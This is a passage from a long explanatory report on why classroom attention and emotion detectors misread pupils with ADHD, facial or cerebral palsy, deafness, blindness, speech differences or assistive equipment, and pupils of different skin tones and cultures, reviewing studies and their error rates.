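Software that estimates attention mostly looks for three signs: eyes on the screen, a still and upright head, and a steady pace of work. Nanjing University's system counted raised heads, GazeTutor treated five seconds without a gaze reading as inattention, and Lumilo's glasses flagged two minutes without activity. These signs are easier to measure than boredom, and the software is often right that a pupil is looking away or has stopped typing. The error usually comes when it infers from this what the pupil is thinking about.

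### Looking and thinking

In *Characterizing Learners' Complex Attentional States During Online Multimedia Learning*, Chandran, Howatt and colleagues (2024) measured where people looked separately from what they were thinking about. They gave adults an online physics lesson and had complete eye-tracking data for 98 of them. About every two minutes, the software asked whether the person had been zoning out. Afterwards, an assistant showed each person video, from a webcam and a camera they had worn, of every moment they had looked away for two seconds or longer, and asked what they had been doing and thinking.

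| Share of lesson time | Thinking about the lesson | Thinking about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the lesson | 75.8% | 2.0% |
| Looking elsewhere | 18.8% | 2.2% |

The researchers could not classify the small remainder. A detector that treated all looking away as inattention would have flagged 21% of the lesson. About 90% of that time would have been false alarms, because people were taking notes, working something out or otherwise thinking about physics. The detector would also have missed nearly half of the time when they were thinking about something else.

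These people knew three devices were recording them, which may be why they were off task so little. The 2.0% is probably too low, because it counts only the 15 seconds before each admission of zoning out, and people admitted it at 23% of the prompts. If their minds wandered for 23% of the time they spent looking at the lesson, the detector would have missed almost nine tenths of their off-task time. Time spent looking elsewhere while thinking about the lesson had no detectable effect on their test scores.

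Under a rule like this, a learner's false alarm rate is the share of her working time that she spends looking away. If she looks away for half of it, her rate is 50%, however hard she is thinking. The experiment did not study disability, but many disabled learners have reasons to look away more than most people.

### Movement and working memory in ADHD

ADHD involves inattention, hyperactivity and impulsiveness, in proportions that vary from person to person. On the traditional view, hyperactive movement is part of the impairment, so a squirming pupil is probably learning less. Mark Rapport's laboratory at the University of Central Florida developed the rival view that movement helps children with ADHD stay alert when a task strains their working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

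In an early experiment, Rapport, Bolden and colleagues (2009) put movement sensors on 12 boys with ADHD and 11 without. Both groups moved more during memory tasks than while using a painting program. This suggests that demanding mental work makes children with and without ADHD more restless, though it doesn't show that restlessness helps.

Sarver, Rapport and colleagues (2015), in *Hyperactivity in Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, examined whether 29 boys with ADHD and 23 without, aged 8 to 12, performed better or worse when they moved more. In each of four sessions, the boys heard jumbled numbers and a letter, and had to repeat the numbers in order, then the letter. The researchers compared each boy with himself by ranking his sessions by how much he moved. Boys with ADHD remembered more when they moved more, but still less than the other boys. The boys without ADHD did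 somewhat worse when they moved more.

Hartanto, Krafft and colleagues (2016) found something similar on a different task. They asked 44 young people aged 10 to 17 to ignore distracting arrows on a screen while wearing a sensor on one ankle. Participants with ADHD moved more vigorously on the trials they got right than on those they got wrong, while the others showed no such difference.

Neither study proves that moving improves thinking, because neither controlled when children moved. A boy who is trying harder than usual may both move more and remember more. In Sarver's study, changes in movement didn't predict changes in how attentive the boys looked, which doesn't fit well with the idea that movement works by improving attention.

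However, the best-known classroom experiment on fidgeting found that young children with ADHD paid less attention when they had fidget spinners. In *To Fidget or Not to Fidget, That Is the Question*, Graziano, Garcia and Lim (2018) alternated periods with and without spinners on a summer programme. But a spinner is a toy that a child can watch, and at first the spinners reduced how much the children moved around. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to hand out spinners, but it is little help in judging whether a child who swings her legs under the desk is paying attention.

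This dispute about causes matters more to a teacher deciding whether to let a pupil fidget than to the accuracy of a detector, which depends only on whether stillness goes with attention. In these experiments, the boys with ADHD did better when they moved more, so a detector that treated movement as a sign of inattention would have been most likely to flag them during their better sessions. The samples were small and the tasks were not lessons, so the pattern may not hold for reading or group work.

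Stillness can also be a misleading sign of attention. Orban, Rapport and colleagues (2018) showed boys with and without ADHD a scene from a *Star Wars* film and a video of a mathematics lesson. The boys with ADHD sat fairly quietly through the film and became restless during the mathematics. A detector could correctly identify their preference for the film, but their fidgeting would not show whether they were struggling to keep up with the lesson or had given up on it.

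### Gaze as a sign of a wandering mind

More sophisticated detectors measure how the eyes move across a page as well as where they point. A reader's eyes pause on a word for a fraction of a second and then jump to the next, and these movements tend to change when the mind wanders. Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings*, compared 13 kinds of model on 14 datasets, testing them on people who were not in the training data. They picked the best model for each dataset by its F1 score. On the five gaze datasets, those models had AUCs of 0.68, 0.62, 0.62, 0.51 and 0.48, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

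For one of the collections that people recorded at home, the model caught 90% of the moments when their minds were wandering. But only 37% of the moments it flagged were actual mind wandering, and minds wandered in 38% of all the moments, so a program that flagged every moment would have done about as well.

Brainwave sensors were not clearly better. An earlier study reported an AUC of 0.88 for recordings of people watching educational videos, but it trained and tested its model on the same people. Bodonhelyi and colleagues used the same collection of recordings but tested their models on new people, as a school would if it bought headbands for a new class. Their best AUC was 0.59.

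Schools cannot rely on any of these results for pupils with ADHD. In two of the five gaze collections, the team left out neurodivergent participants to make the results comparable. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it continues an old gap in the research. Wong, Bryck and colleagues (2023) wrote that research on gaze and learning had dealt almost exclusively with neurotypical (not neurodivergent) students. They used ordinary webcams to track the eyes of 43 neurodivergent students as they read.

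A larger study tested whether software could use gaze to tell neurodivergent readers from others. For *Using Webcam-Based Eye Tracking during a Learning Task to Understand Neurodivergence*, Jaiyeola, Wong and colleagues (2025) recruited 354 adults, of whom 176 described themselves as neurodivergent and 75 reported ADHD or ADD, an older name for ADHD. Participants read 40 paragraphs about consumer behaviour while webcams in their homes tracked their eyes. A model using gaze and features of the text identified the neurodivergent readers with an AUC of 0.60, and particular diagnoses with AUCs from 0.53 to 0.61.

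This predicts who is neurodivergent, not who is paying attention. The weak result suggests that the two groups' eye movements overlap a great deal, at least when recorded by webcam. A single attention detector still may not suit both groups, because two readers may pause equally often, one because she is confused and the other because she is daydreaming. To find out whether a pause means the same thing in both groups, researchers have to compare gaze with attention separately within each.

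That comparison depends on good labels, which are hard to get. Bodonhelyi and colleagues note that there is still no reliable objective marker of mind wandering, so researchers rely on what people report. In several of the 14 collections, people pressed a key when they noticed that their minds had wandered. Noticing may be harder for people with ADHD. *Tracking Distraction* (Franklin, Mrazek and colleagues, 2017) found that people with more symptoms of ADHD had more disruptive mind wandering and were less aware of it. If a learner often drifts off without noticing, much of her inattention will be labelled as attention, and a detector trained on those labels will miss it. Interrupting her to ask whether her mind has wandered reduces this problem.

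Laboratory results may also not hold in a classroom, where pupils look at a teacher, a board, their notes and one another. *Through the Student’s Lens*, a study in which 15 college students wore eye-tracking glasses over eight weeks, states that it is unclear whether eye movements can reliably show mind wandering in real classes.

### The restless pupil and the quiet one

A system that measures only posture or gaze direction is likely to make two kinds of error with pupils who have ADHD. It will raise false alarms about a pupil who rocks on her chair and looks around while she follows the lesson. It will also miss the inattention of a pupil with mainly inattentive ADHD who sits still and faces the teacher while thinking about her weekend, because her posture and gaze don't change when her attention drifts.

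The two errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose a detector has a false alarm rate of 20% for pupils without ADHD, 35% for restless pupils with ADHD and 5% for quiet pupils with ADHD. If half of the pupils with ADHD are restless and half are quiet, their average is also 20%. A school that compared pupils only by diagnosis would find equal false alarm rates and might conclude that the system was fair.

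A higher number of flags for pupils with ADHD does not prove that a detector is biased. *Quantifying ADHD Classroom Inattentiveness, Its Moderators, and Variability* (Kofler, Rapport and Alderson, 2008) combined the results of classroom observations and found that children with ADHD were on task about 75% of the time, against 88% for their classmates. At those rates, a detector that catches 80% of off-task moments and wrongly flags 10% of on-task moments in both groups would flag pupils with ADHD in 27.5% of moments and their classmates in 18.4%.

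The 75% may be too low, however. Observers usually judge whether a child is on task partly by where she is looking, so they may have counted some children who were listening with their eyes elsewhere as off task. A gaze detector checked against their labels would then seem more accurate than it is. Software that monitors exams can also mistake movement for misconduct.

### Bias in predicting test scores

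In a conference paper on the causes of ADHD bias in educational software, Lee, Belitz and colleagues (2025) audited a model that predicted students' test scores from their behaviour in learning software and their survey answers about how they studied. The model doesn't estimate attention, so its errors don't show how often an attention detector would wrongly flag a student with ADHD.

The usual fairness measures showed no significant difference between students with and without ADHD. But the researchers saw signs that the model underestimated the scores of some students with ADHD. To find the cause, they used SHAP, a technique that calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction. An input that contributes most when the prediction is most wrong may be causing the error.

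The measures that stood out were those meant to capture effective study strategies, and their link to the model's errors was stronger for students with ADHD. This is probably because some of these students learned well in ways that the model's designers had not counted as effective. The study found a correlation, which doesn't establish that these measures caused the errors. A stronger test would be to change the measures and check whether the underestimates disappeared.

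The method may be more useful to a school than the result. The model used no camera and would have passed a standard audit. Its reference norm was in the definition of good studying, which somebody wrote before training began. A log-based attention detector that treats regular, evenly paced work as a sign of engagement could similarly misjudge a pupil who works in bursts.

### Facial palsy and cerebral palsy

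Many face-reading programs first place points, called landmarks, on the brows, eyelids, nose, lips and jaw. They then use the positions of these points to detect which parts of the face have moved and infer an expression from those movements. Facial palsy, a weakness or paralysis that often affects one side of the face, can cause errors at both stages.

In *Toward an Automatic System for Computer-Aided Assessment in Facial Palsy*, Guarin, Yunusova and colleagues (2020) tested how accurately software trained on healthy faces places facial landmarks. They used photographs of 200 people with facial palsy and ten without, each making eight expressions, and marked 68 points on every face by hand. The average distance between the software's points and theirs, adjusted for face size, was 8.56 for people with facial palsy, about a fifth higher than the 7.09 for people without it.

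When the researchers trained a model on photographs of patients, the error for people with facial palsy fell to 6.03, lower than the original software's error on healthy faces. A modest amount of the right data can therefore fix this part of the problem. The researchers wanted to help doctors measure facial movement and did not test whether software could tell what the patients felt.

Software that places every facial landmark correctly could still misread a pupil's expression. If half of her mouth doesn't move, even her happiest smile is lopsided. Textbooks of facial expression describe a mouth raised at one corner as contempt, and the software could report the same. In Moebius syndrome, a rare condition present from birth, both sides of the face may hardly move, and the software would probably report a neutral face all day.

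People make this mistake too. In *Communicating Without the Face* (Bogart, Tickle-Degnen and Ambady, 2014), observers rated people with severe facial paralysis as less happy than those with milder paralysis. But they also gave higher happiness ratings to people whose voices and bodies were more expressive, and many people with facial paralysis learn to express themselves this way. A teacher can learn to listen for vocal cues such as laughter, but a system that analyses only faces cannot detect them.

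Cerebral palsy affects movement and posture, and sometimes the muscles of the face. A pupil may have difficulty holding up her head, so a system that counts raised heads will mark her as inattentive. In the dyskinetic form, involuntary movements often increase when people try to do something or become excited, so a pupil might grimace and twist most when she is trying hardest to answer a question. A detector could easily record this as pain, anger or distraction. This is an inference from how the condition and the software work, not a measured error rate. A school considering such a system would have to test it with the pupil herself, supervised by someone who can recognise when she is concentrating.

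### The grammar of a signing face

In sign languages, facial expressions convey grammar as well as emotion. Users of American Sign Language raise their eyebrows to ask a yes-or-no question and usually lower them to ask who, what, where or why. Lowered brows are also part of the standard expressions for anger and confusion, so software that doesn't account for signing may label a deaf pupil as angry when she asks her interpreter where to find the answer.

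In *Exploring the Performance of Facial Expression Recognition Technologies on Deaf Adults and Their Children*, Shaffer (2018) tested six commercial facial expression recognition services on 750 photographs of five deaf people, five hearing people and five hearing people with deaf parents. All the participants posed six emotions, and the deaf and deaf-parent groups also made six grammatical expressions from American Sign Language. The services often labelled the grammatical expressions as negative emotions.

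The services also failed more often to find the faces of the deaf participants. When they found a face, they recognised posed emotions better in the deaf participants and those with deaf parents than in the hearing participants, perhaps because people who sign are used to making clear expressions. With five people in each group, either difference might come from one or two individuals. The finding that the services mistake grammatical expressions for emotion is more convincing, because it follows from how the language works. The services have changed since 2018, but training them on more pictures of emotion would not correct this mistake unless the training also showed which expressions are grammatical.

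Deaf pupils may also need to look away from the teacher to follow the lesson. A pupil with an interpreter watches the interpreter, who may stand well to one side of the teacher and the board. She can't follow the signing while looking down to take notes. A pupil who reads live captions on a tablet may spend much of the lesson with her head down. A detector that uses facing the teacher as a sign of attention would wrongly classify both pupils as inattentive.

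### Eyes that a tracker cannot use

Most eye trackers need the user to look at a series of dots on the screen before they can work accurately. A blind student cannot do this. If the software reports that it has no usable reading, it is not wrong, although the school has paid for something that doesn't work for her. If it treats the missing reading as inattention, as GazeTutor did, it will flag her continually.

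Systems that use only head position are no better suited to a blind pupil, who may turn an ear towards the teacher instead of her face, or lower her head to read braille. In a class like those at Nanjing, she would have been counted among the lowered heads while she was reading.

Partial sight causes less obvious errors, because the tracker may produce a reading that looks normal. People who have lost their central vision often look slightly to one side of what they want to see, so the software may place their gaze on the wrong line or off the page. Nystagmus makes the eyes move rhythmically and involuntarily, and many people with it turn their heads to an angle where their eyes move less. A detector that relies on jumps and pauses in gaze could misclassify the rhythmic movement as restless searching, and one that relies on head position could misclassify the turned head as looking away.

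Webcam data is patchy even when researchers ask people to sit in good light. Jaiyeola and colleagues began with 14,160 readings of single paragraphs and had to discard 30% because of poor or incomplete data. Researchers can leave such cases out of their analysis, but a teacher's dashboard has to display something. It should show "no reading" in these cases and report how often they occur for each pupil. These figures matter because a test that leaves out unusable data may exclude the learners for whom the system works worst.

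### Hesitation and slurred speech

Voice detectors often use speed, loudness, pitch and the length of pauses. A tutor such as ITSpoke, which tried to detect uncertainty, relies on hesitation as a sign that the student is unsure. But a pupil who stutters may know exactly what she wants to say and still repeat the first sound, stretch it, or be unable to produce any sound for several seconds. Dysarthria, weakness or poor control of the muscles used for speech, can make a voice slow, slurred or flat, which software might label as tiredness or boredom.

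There is better evidence of errors in recognising words than in recognising feelings. In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, Lea and colleagues at Apple (2023) recorded 91 people who stutter as they gave voice commands and dictated messages. A consumer speech recognition system got the equivalent of 25.4 words wrong in every 100. After the team adapted it, the figure fell to 9.9, and the system cut people off 79% less often.

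These results matter in classrooms because many AI tutors now transcribe speech and use a language model to assess the text. If the system cuts a pupil off during a block, the model receives only part of the answer and may label the pupil as confused or as having given up. Apple's improvements show that developers can prevent many of these failures. But even a perfect transcript would not correct a detector that estimates confidence from the length of the silence before a word.

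Some pupils speak through a communication device, choosing words or symbols that a synthetic voice reads out. The device sets the voice's pitch and rhythm, so they carry little or no information about how the pupil feels. During long silences, the pupil is working to compose a sentence. A voice detector should therefore give no estimate for these pupils. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil is following can ask a question and wait for the answer.

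### Pauses in the log

Software that records only clicks and answers avoids these problems with faces, eyes and voices, but it has another problem, because the time between two actions depends partly on the equipment a pupil uses. A pupil using a screen reader, which reads the screen aloud, may need to hear a whole question, and perhaps a table, before she can do anything that the software records.

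Switch access is slower. A pupil who can't use a keyboard may control the computer with a switch, in this case one large button. The software highlights each row of an on-screen keypad in turn until she presses the button, then each key in that row until she presses it again. If the keypad has four rows of four keys and the highlight moves every 1.5 seconds, choosing a key takes about five steps on average, or 7.5 seconds. A four-character answer followed by Enter takes about 38 seconds, and longer if she misses a row and has to wait for it to come round again.

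If the mathematics program logs only the finished answer, those 38 seconds look like a pause. The MATHia detectors relied mainly on the 20 seconds before the moment they classified, so such a pause could fill the whole clip. The same gap in another pupil's log might well be due to boredom. A pupil using a screen reader may also press a key many times in quick succession to move past menus and buttons, and a program that logs each press could wrongly classify this as careless clicking.

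The claim that these pauses and bursts cause wrong flags is an inference from how the equipment works, not a finding from tests on learners who use it. The closest evidence is mildly reassuring. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, cite a study by Zambrano and colleagues of two kinds of log-based model, one that detected careless mistakes and one that estimated what a pupil had learned. Both worked almost equally well for pupils with and without special needs.

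However, neither model estimated boredom or attention, and "special needs" covers very different pupils. Suppose that a detector has a false alarm rate of 10% for 97 pupils with special needs and 90% for three who use switches. The average for the whole group would be 12.4%, close enough to 10% to hide the problem for those three. The audit of MATHia could not have settled the question either, because Nasiar and colleagues grouped pupils by how they answered the question "Who am I?", and disability was not among the five categories that emerged.

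This would not be difficult to test. Researchers could ask learners who use switches or screen readers to work through problems at their own pace, record when each step became physically possible, and ask at intervals whether they were still thinking about the problem. If the software then subtracted the time the equipment needed, the false alarm rate should fall if the pauses were causing the false alarms. To make this correction in everyday use, the software would need data showing that a learner was using such equipment, so she would give up some privacy for a fairer reading.

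## Do detectors work across cultures, communities and skin tones?

When a pupil stops clicking to ask a classmate for help, the software logs the same kind of pause as it does for a switch user. Whether pupils ask a classmate, the teacher or the software depends partly on what is usual at their school, so a detector built in one community may fail in another. Researchers use the term "population validity" for a detector's ability to work on groups other than the one it was built on.

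A detector can lack population validity because it measures some faces less accurately than others. People may also express the same feeling differently, or learn to hide it from a teacher. Silence or lowered eyes may mean attention in one classroom and something else in another. More varied photographs can reduce the measurement errors, but a developer can't learn from them what a pupil's silence means.

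### Skin tone, lighting and camera angle

The best classroom evidence on skin tone comes from *Do Emotion Recognition Models Generalize to Classrooms?* (Sadashiva, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026), a study by Gautam Biswas's group at Vanderbilt University. The researchers tested three models on video of 69 students aged 11 to 18. Some students worked in small groups at laptops, and others moved around a room acting out scientific processes while four cameras filmed them.

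EmoNet and HSEmotion come from academic research, and iMotions is a commercial product. Each model estimated valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is), usually on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers compared the average error across the six Fitzpatrick skin types, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest).

| Model | Valence error, type I | Valence error, type VI | Arousal error, type I | Arousal error, type VI |
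|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoNet | 0.179 | 0.230 | 0.198 | 0.251 |
| HSEmotion | 0.211 | 0.262 | 0.231 | 0.279 |
| iMotions | 0.240 | 0.312 | 0.260 | 0.337 |

Errors rose at every step from the lightest to the darkest skin type in all three models. iMotions had the largest valence gap, at 0.072, and its arousal gap was 0.077. EmoNet's valence error was 28% higher for the darkest type than for the lightest. But its error for the darkest type was still lower than iMotions' for the lightest, so the choice of product may affect a dark-skinned pupil's reading more than her skin tone does. With EmoNet, she would still get a less accurate reading than her lighter-skinned classmates.

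These averages don't show the direction of the errors. If a model rates dark-skinned pupils as unhappier than they are, it will raise false alarms about distress. If its estimates are less precise for these pupils, it will both raise false alarms and miss more real distress. A school would need to know which kind of error the model makes.

The models' confidence scores were also less reliable for darker skin. Calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, roughly doubled between skin types I and VI, from 0.051 to 0.100 for EmoNet. Showing teachers only high-confidence readings would therefore protect dark-skinned pupils less from misreadings.

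The researchers also tested how much a model's estimate changed between a reference image and a version that differed only in camera angle, lighting, resolution or skin tone. People checked 7,430 of these pairs, including 2,400 for skin tone. The skin-tone pairs presumably required edited images, since a student has only one skin tone. Editing isolates the effect of colour by keeping the face, expression and moment the same. But it can leave traces that affect the model, and it may not reproduce how cameras lose detail in dark skin in poor light.

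Averaged across the models, the effect of skin tone was 0.92 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 for lighting, 1.04 for camera angle and 0.76 for resolution. The exact order means little, because it depends on how far the researchers turned the camera or dimmed the light. More importantly, errors caused by skin tone keep affecting the same pupils, whereas lighting and camera angle can change when a school moves a lamp or camera, or when pupils change seats.

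Some of the gap is fairly easy to remove. The team retrained only part of each network, using altered copies of images, a method called data augmentation. This halved the average gap between the lightest and darkest skin types, from 0.06 to 0.03. The result is encouraging, but the sample had only 69 students across six skin types, an average of fewer than 12 per type, so a few unusual faces could affect the figures. Buyers should ask for the same test on pupils and classrooms not used in the retraining.

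An earlier study from the same laboratory had a weaker method for checking whether the emotion labels were correct. In *Identifying and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Student Emotional Analysis*, Ashwin and Biswas (2024) ran iMotions and a retrained version of HSEmotion on video of 53 students. This produced about 9.18 million labels, and the two programs agreed on 83% of them. There were too many disagreements to check by hand, so the researchers used each program as the benchmark for the other. If both programs had mistaken a student's confusion for sadness, the comparison would have counted them as correct. The researchers report more misclassification for students with darker skin but give no rates for each group.

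Ashwin and Biswas also tried several ways to reduce bias. They gave one version of a model information about students' sensitive attributes, so that it could allow for them, and trained another to discard such information. The basic model's average precision over eight expressions was 68%, compared with 70% for the version that used the information and 65% for the one that discarded it. Data augmentation raised all three versions to 77% or 78%. But these figures combine all students, so they don't show whether the gap between groups narrowed. The best version reached only 56% for confusion, the state that interested the team most.

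One likely cause of the gap is a shortage of dark-skinned faces in the data. *TrustSkin* (2025) found dark skin in only 52 of 2,864 test images from the AffectNet collection, and differences of up to 0.08 in F1 score between skin-tone groups. With 52 images, even a simple accuracy figure of 60% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the F1 differences could be due to chance. The test set has too few dark-skinned faces to establish or rule out a real gap.

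Skin tone is difficult to measure. *TrustSkin* criticises the Fitzpatrick scale, which the Vanderbilt group used, as biased towards lighter skin and unsuitable for tests of fairness. A program can instead calculate skin tone from the colours in an image, but lighting affects those colours, so a pupil might be classed as lighter-skinned beside a window than at the back of the room.

### Anger scores for Black and white athletes

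Software can also score two clearly photographed faces with similar expressions differently. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue tested two commercial services on photographs of about 400 professional basketball players. Face++ scored Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled to the same degree. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but that difference disappeared as their smiles widened.

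Rhue didn't know what the players felt, so the audit measured unequal treatment of similar faces, not accuracy. Differences in how the players expressed emotion probably don't explain all of the unequal treatment, because Rhue controlled for smiling. Biased labels, which a better camera would not fix, are a more plausible cause, given that trainee teachers also see anger too often in Black children.

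The scores are out of date because the products have changed, but Rhue's method is still useful because a vendor can compare scores for matched expressions without knowing what anyone felt. Unequal scores would be a good reason to reject a product, though one that passes this test might still not work.

### Expressions and display rules

In *Facial expressions of emotion are not culturally universal* (2012), Rachael Jack of the University of Glasgow and colleagues tested whether people in different cultures look for the same signs of emotion. They showed 15 European and 15 East Asian observers a computer-generated face that made random combinations of movements. After each combination, the observer chose one of six emotions or "don't know" and rated the emotion's strength. From the choices over thousands of trials, the researchers worked out which movements each person associated with each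 emotion.

The European observers associated each of the six emotions with a fairly distinct set of facial movements. The East Asian observers associated surprise, fear, disgust and anger with movements that overlapped more, and they relied more on movements around the eyes to judge an emotion's strength.

This experiment measured what people look for in a face, not what their own faces do when they feel something. It is therefore most relevant to labelling, since raters in Glasgow and Beijing might label the same video of a pupil differently. The list of six emotions came from Western research, which may have caused some of the overlap. *Four Not Six* (2016), a later study by Jack's group, used many more emotion words and found four patterns of facial movement that both cultures shared. These patterns conveyed broad messages about qualities such as pleasantness and arousal, and each culture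 added its own variations.

*Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (2014) compared people in the United States with Himba people in north-western Namibia, who had much less exposure to Western media. Maria Gendron and colleagues asked both groups to sort 36 photographs of posed expressions into piles, one for each feeling. The Himba participants grouped the smiling faces together and, for the most part, the wide-eyed ones, but they mixed many of the others. They also tended to describe the faces as actions, such as laughing or looking, where Americans named feelings. Someone who sees a face as "looking" may find none of a detector's emotion labels natural.

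Gendron's critics think the results depend too much on the task. Disa Sauter had earlier found that Himba listeners could match emotional sounds, such as laughs and cries, to stories about emotions. Gendron's group found much less agreement in a similar study. Sauter and colleagues replied in 2015 that they had checked whether each listener understood a story before testing them, and that Gendron's group had not. Gendron's group answered that such checking can teach people the expected answer. The dispute is about voices, but it applies to any test in which people from one culture must use another culture's emotion categories.

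*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study on the critics' side. The researchers used software to find 16 kinds of expression in about six million videos from 144 countries, then examined when each appeared, for example at weddings or sporting events. The links between expressions and situations were about 70% similar across 12 regions.

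This considerable similarity makes it hard to defend the view that each culture has an unrelated set of expressions. But the software had learned its 16 categories from English-speaking raters in India, so it applied their interpretations of faces to every region. The study also measured averages rather than individuals, as did the experiment with 2,185 videos. Even if a smile is a reasonable sign of pleasure in many countries, a frown over a mathematics problem is still ambiguous in all of them.

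People also follow display rules, unwritten rules about who may show which feelings to whom. In an experiment that Wallace Friesen reported in 1972, Japanese and American students watched unpleasant films. Their expressions were similar when they watched alone, but with a researcher present, the Japanese students more often covered their discomfort with a smile. Alan Fridlund has disputed that this shows a rule for hiding real feelings, because an expression in company may be a message to the other person. Under either explanation, a pupil who is lost but smiles politely at the teacher will look content to a detector.

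Some systems are built for students in one culture with data from another, and aren't tested on the students they are meant for. The Soroti prototype, built for a Ugandan university, was trained on DAiSEE, a set of recordings of 112 students in India. Its developers tested it on images from the same set, so its accuracy figure doesn't show whether it recognises boredom in Ugandan students. A study in Uganda would need students' own accounts, or labels from people who know how students there behave in a lecture. One person can also differ in several ways at once, which is partly why researchers have built personal models for autistic children in two countries.

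### Silence, lowered eyes and asking for help

In some families and schools, adults expect a child to lower her eyes when they speak to her, as a sign of respect. A system that counts raised heads or eye contact will record this politeness as inattention. Children can also learn where to look while they think. In *Cultural Display Rules Drive Eye Gaze During Thinking* (2006), Anjanie McCarthy and colleagues asked people in Canada, Trinidad and Japan questions they had to work out. The Canadians and Trinidadians tended to look up, whereas the Japanese participants looked down. A detector that treats a raised head as a sign of attention would therefore have been more likely to misjudge the Japanese participants.

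Silence is equally hard to interpret. Heejung Kim's *We Talk, Therefore We Think?* (2002) compared American students of East Asian and European descent as they solved reasoning problems. Thinking aloud made the East Asian American students perform worse but didn't affect the others. Software that counts talking as participation would give these students low scores for working silently, which suits them, and a teacher who responded by making them talk might make them perform worse.

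Children can also learn by watching someone else's work. Maricela Correa-Chávez and Barbara Rogoff (2009) showed children how to build a toy while a sibling waited nearby with something else to play with. The waiting children from traditional Mayan families in Guatemala watched more steadily than the European American children, and later needed less help building the same toy. A gaze detector that counted looking away from one's own task as inattention would have flagged the children who were learning the most.

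All these findings are averages, and many individuals don't fit them. A quiet East Asian American pupil may be quiet because she doesn't understand the lesson. A school that chose a "Japanese" or "Mayan" setting for a pupil would have to classify her by ethnicity, and it would be replacing one norm with another.

Log-based systems can misinterpret cultural differences too. In *Towards understanding how to assess help seeking behavior*, Ogan, Walker and colleagues (2015) studied students in Costa Rica, the Philippines and the United States. For each country, they modelled which ways of seeking help went with better learning, then tested that model on the other two countries. The models transferred to some extent between the United States and the Philippines, but not between either country and Costa Rica. The Costa Rican students worked together more and so got much of their help from other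 people, which the software did not record.

The models in that study predicted learning, not confusion, but the same habit could also cause a confusion detector to miss more confused pupils. Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector flags every request for a hint. In one class, pupils ask for a hint in 60 of 100 confused moments and in 45 of 900 other moments. The miss rate is 40%, the false alarm rate is 5% and the AUC is 0.78. Pupils in another class are confused just as often, but in 40 of the 60 moments when they would have asked for a hint, they ask a neighbour instead. The miss rate rises to 80% and the AUC falls to 0.58, although the software has not changed. The teacher sees 20 correct flags instead of 60 and may conclude that this class finds the material easier.

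"Culture" may be too broad an explanation for what happened in Costa Rica. The researchers suggest classroom practice as the cause, and practice can vary between two schools in the same city. Seating pupils in pairs may change the data as much as collecting it in another country.

### Do detectors transfer between towns?

Ocumpaugh and Baker, who helped develop the BROMP observation method, and their colleagues tested whether detectors would transfer between urban, suburban and rural students in one region, the north-eastern United States. In *Population validity for educational data mining models* (2014), they used students' log data from ASSISTments, a middle-school mathematics program, to build detectors of four affective states. Detectors trained mainly on one group did not generalise to the others. Training on all three groups together helped, but not enough for the detectors to work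 well for everyone. Detectors transferred better between urban and suburban students than to rural students.

Five years later, a much larger study, *Generalizability of Sensor-Free Affect Detection Models in a Longitudinal Dataset* (Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello, 2019), found nearly the opposite. It used a school year of data from 69,174 students on an online mathematics platform, grouped by demographic features and by how they typically used the platform. A model trained on one group worked about as well on the others, and separate models for each group did only slightly better than a single model for everybody.

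Training-set size may explain part of the disagreement. In simulations, Jensen and colleagues found that training on fewer than 1,500 students produced unstable models, making it hard to judge whether they generalised. Classroom observers can seldom label that many students, and an earlier set of detectors for ASSISTments used only 229. Some of the poor transfer in 2014 may therefore have come from models fitted to chance patterns in a small sample. A researcher could check this by also testing each detector on new students from its own group. An unstable detector should do badly on them too, whereas failure only on rural students would suggest a real difference between the groups.

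Another difference is that observers labelled the ASSISTments students, whereas students in the larger study reported their own emotions. *Time to Scale* (Hutt, Grafsgaard and D'Mello, 2019) describes 133,966 instances of 18 affective states, or about two per student. If observers are better at reading students who resemble those they trained on, they will mislabel rural students more often, and a detector could appear to fail because of those mistakes. Self-reports avoid this problem, although students in different places may not mean the same thing by "frustrated".

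Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues (2024), in *Says who?*, note that a student may have little interest in the material but be willing to work at it. She might report boredom while an observer records concentration, and neither would be obviously wrong. They also explain that when BROMP is adapted for another country, two observers have to agree with each other, not with someone certified in the United States. This lets the labels reflect local knowledge, but it also means that "boredom" may refer to slightly different things in two countries. A detector that fails in a new country may therefore have accurately learned the labels it was trained on.

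The studies also used different signals and groups. The larger study used generic features of online activity, such as watching a video or taking a quiz, that don't depend on expert knowledge of the subject. These probably transfer more easily than details of how a student handles hints in a particular program, though they may also contain less information about how the student feels. The larger study also defined its groups partly by how students used the platform, so a rural student could be in the same group as a city student with similar habits.

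A detector can transfer well across groups and still work poorly. For example, a detector with an AUC of 0.60 in every group has excellent population validity but is nearly useless for deciding which pupil needs help.

Both results can be true. The 2019 study is the stronger evidence on whether one log-based model can serve large groups of students on the same platform, because it had enough data to tell a failure to transfer from an unstable model. It is much weaker evidence about small groups, because errors on a few students barely change an average over thousands, and it doesn't cover camera-based detectors or students in other countries. A rural school considering a detector developed in cities still has good reason to test it on its own pupils first.

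### Differences within one American city

Nasiar and colleagues, whose MATHia results for boys and girls appeared earlier, also looked for differences of culture and identity among students in the same classrooms. The schools are in a small north-eastern city with a large immigrant population. The researchers grouped students by their answers to "Who am I?" rather than by official categories. Ninety-five students had both usable answers and observations of their affect.

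The confusion detector was barely better than guessing for students who named a particular West African nationality, which the paper withholds to protect the schools' identity. Its AUC was 0.55 for these students, compared with 0.66 for students who named another race or nationality and 0.65 for those who mentioned neither. The other three detectors showed no such disadvantage for the West African students, and the frustration detector had a slightly higher AUC for them than for the others (0.79 against 0.76).

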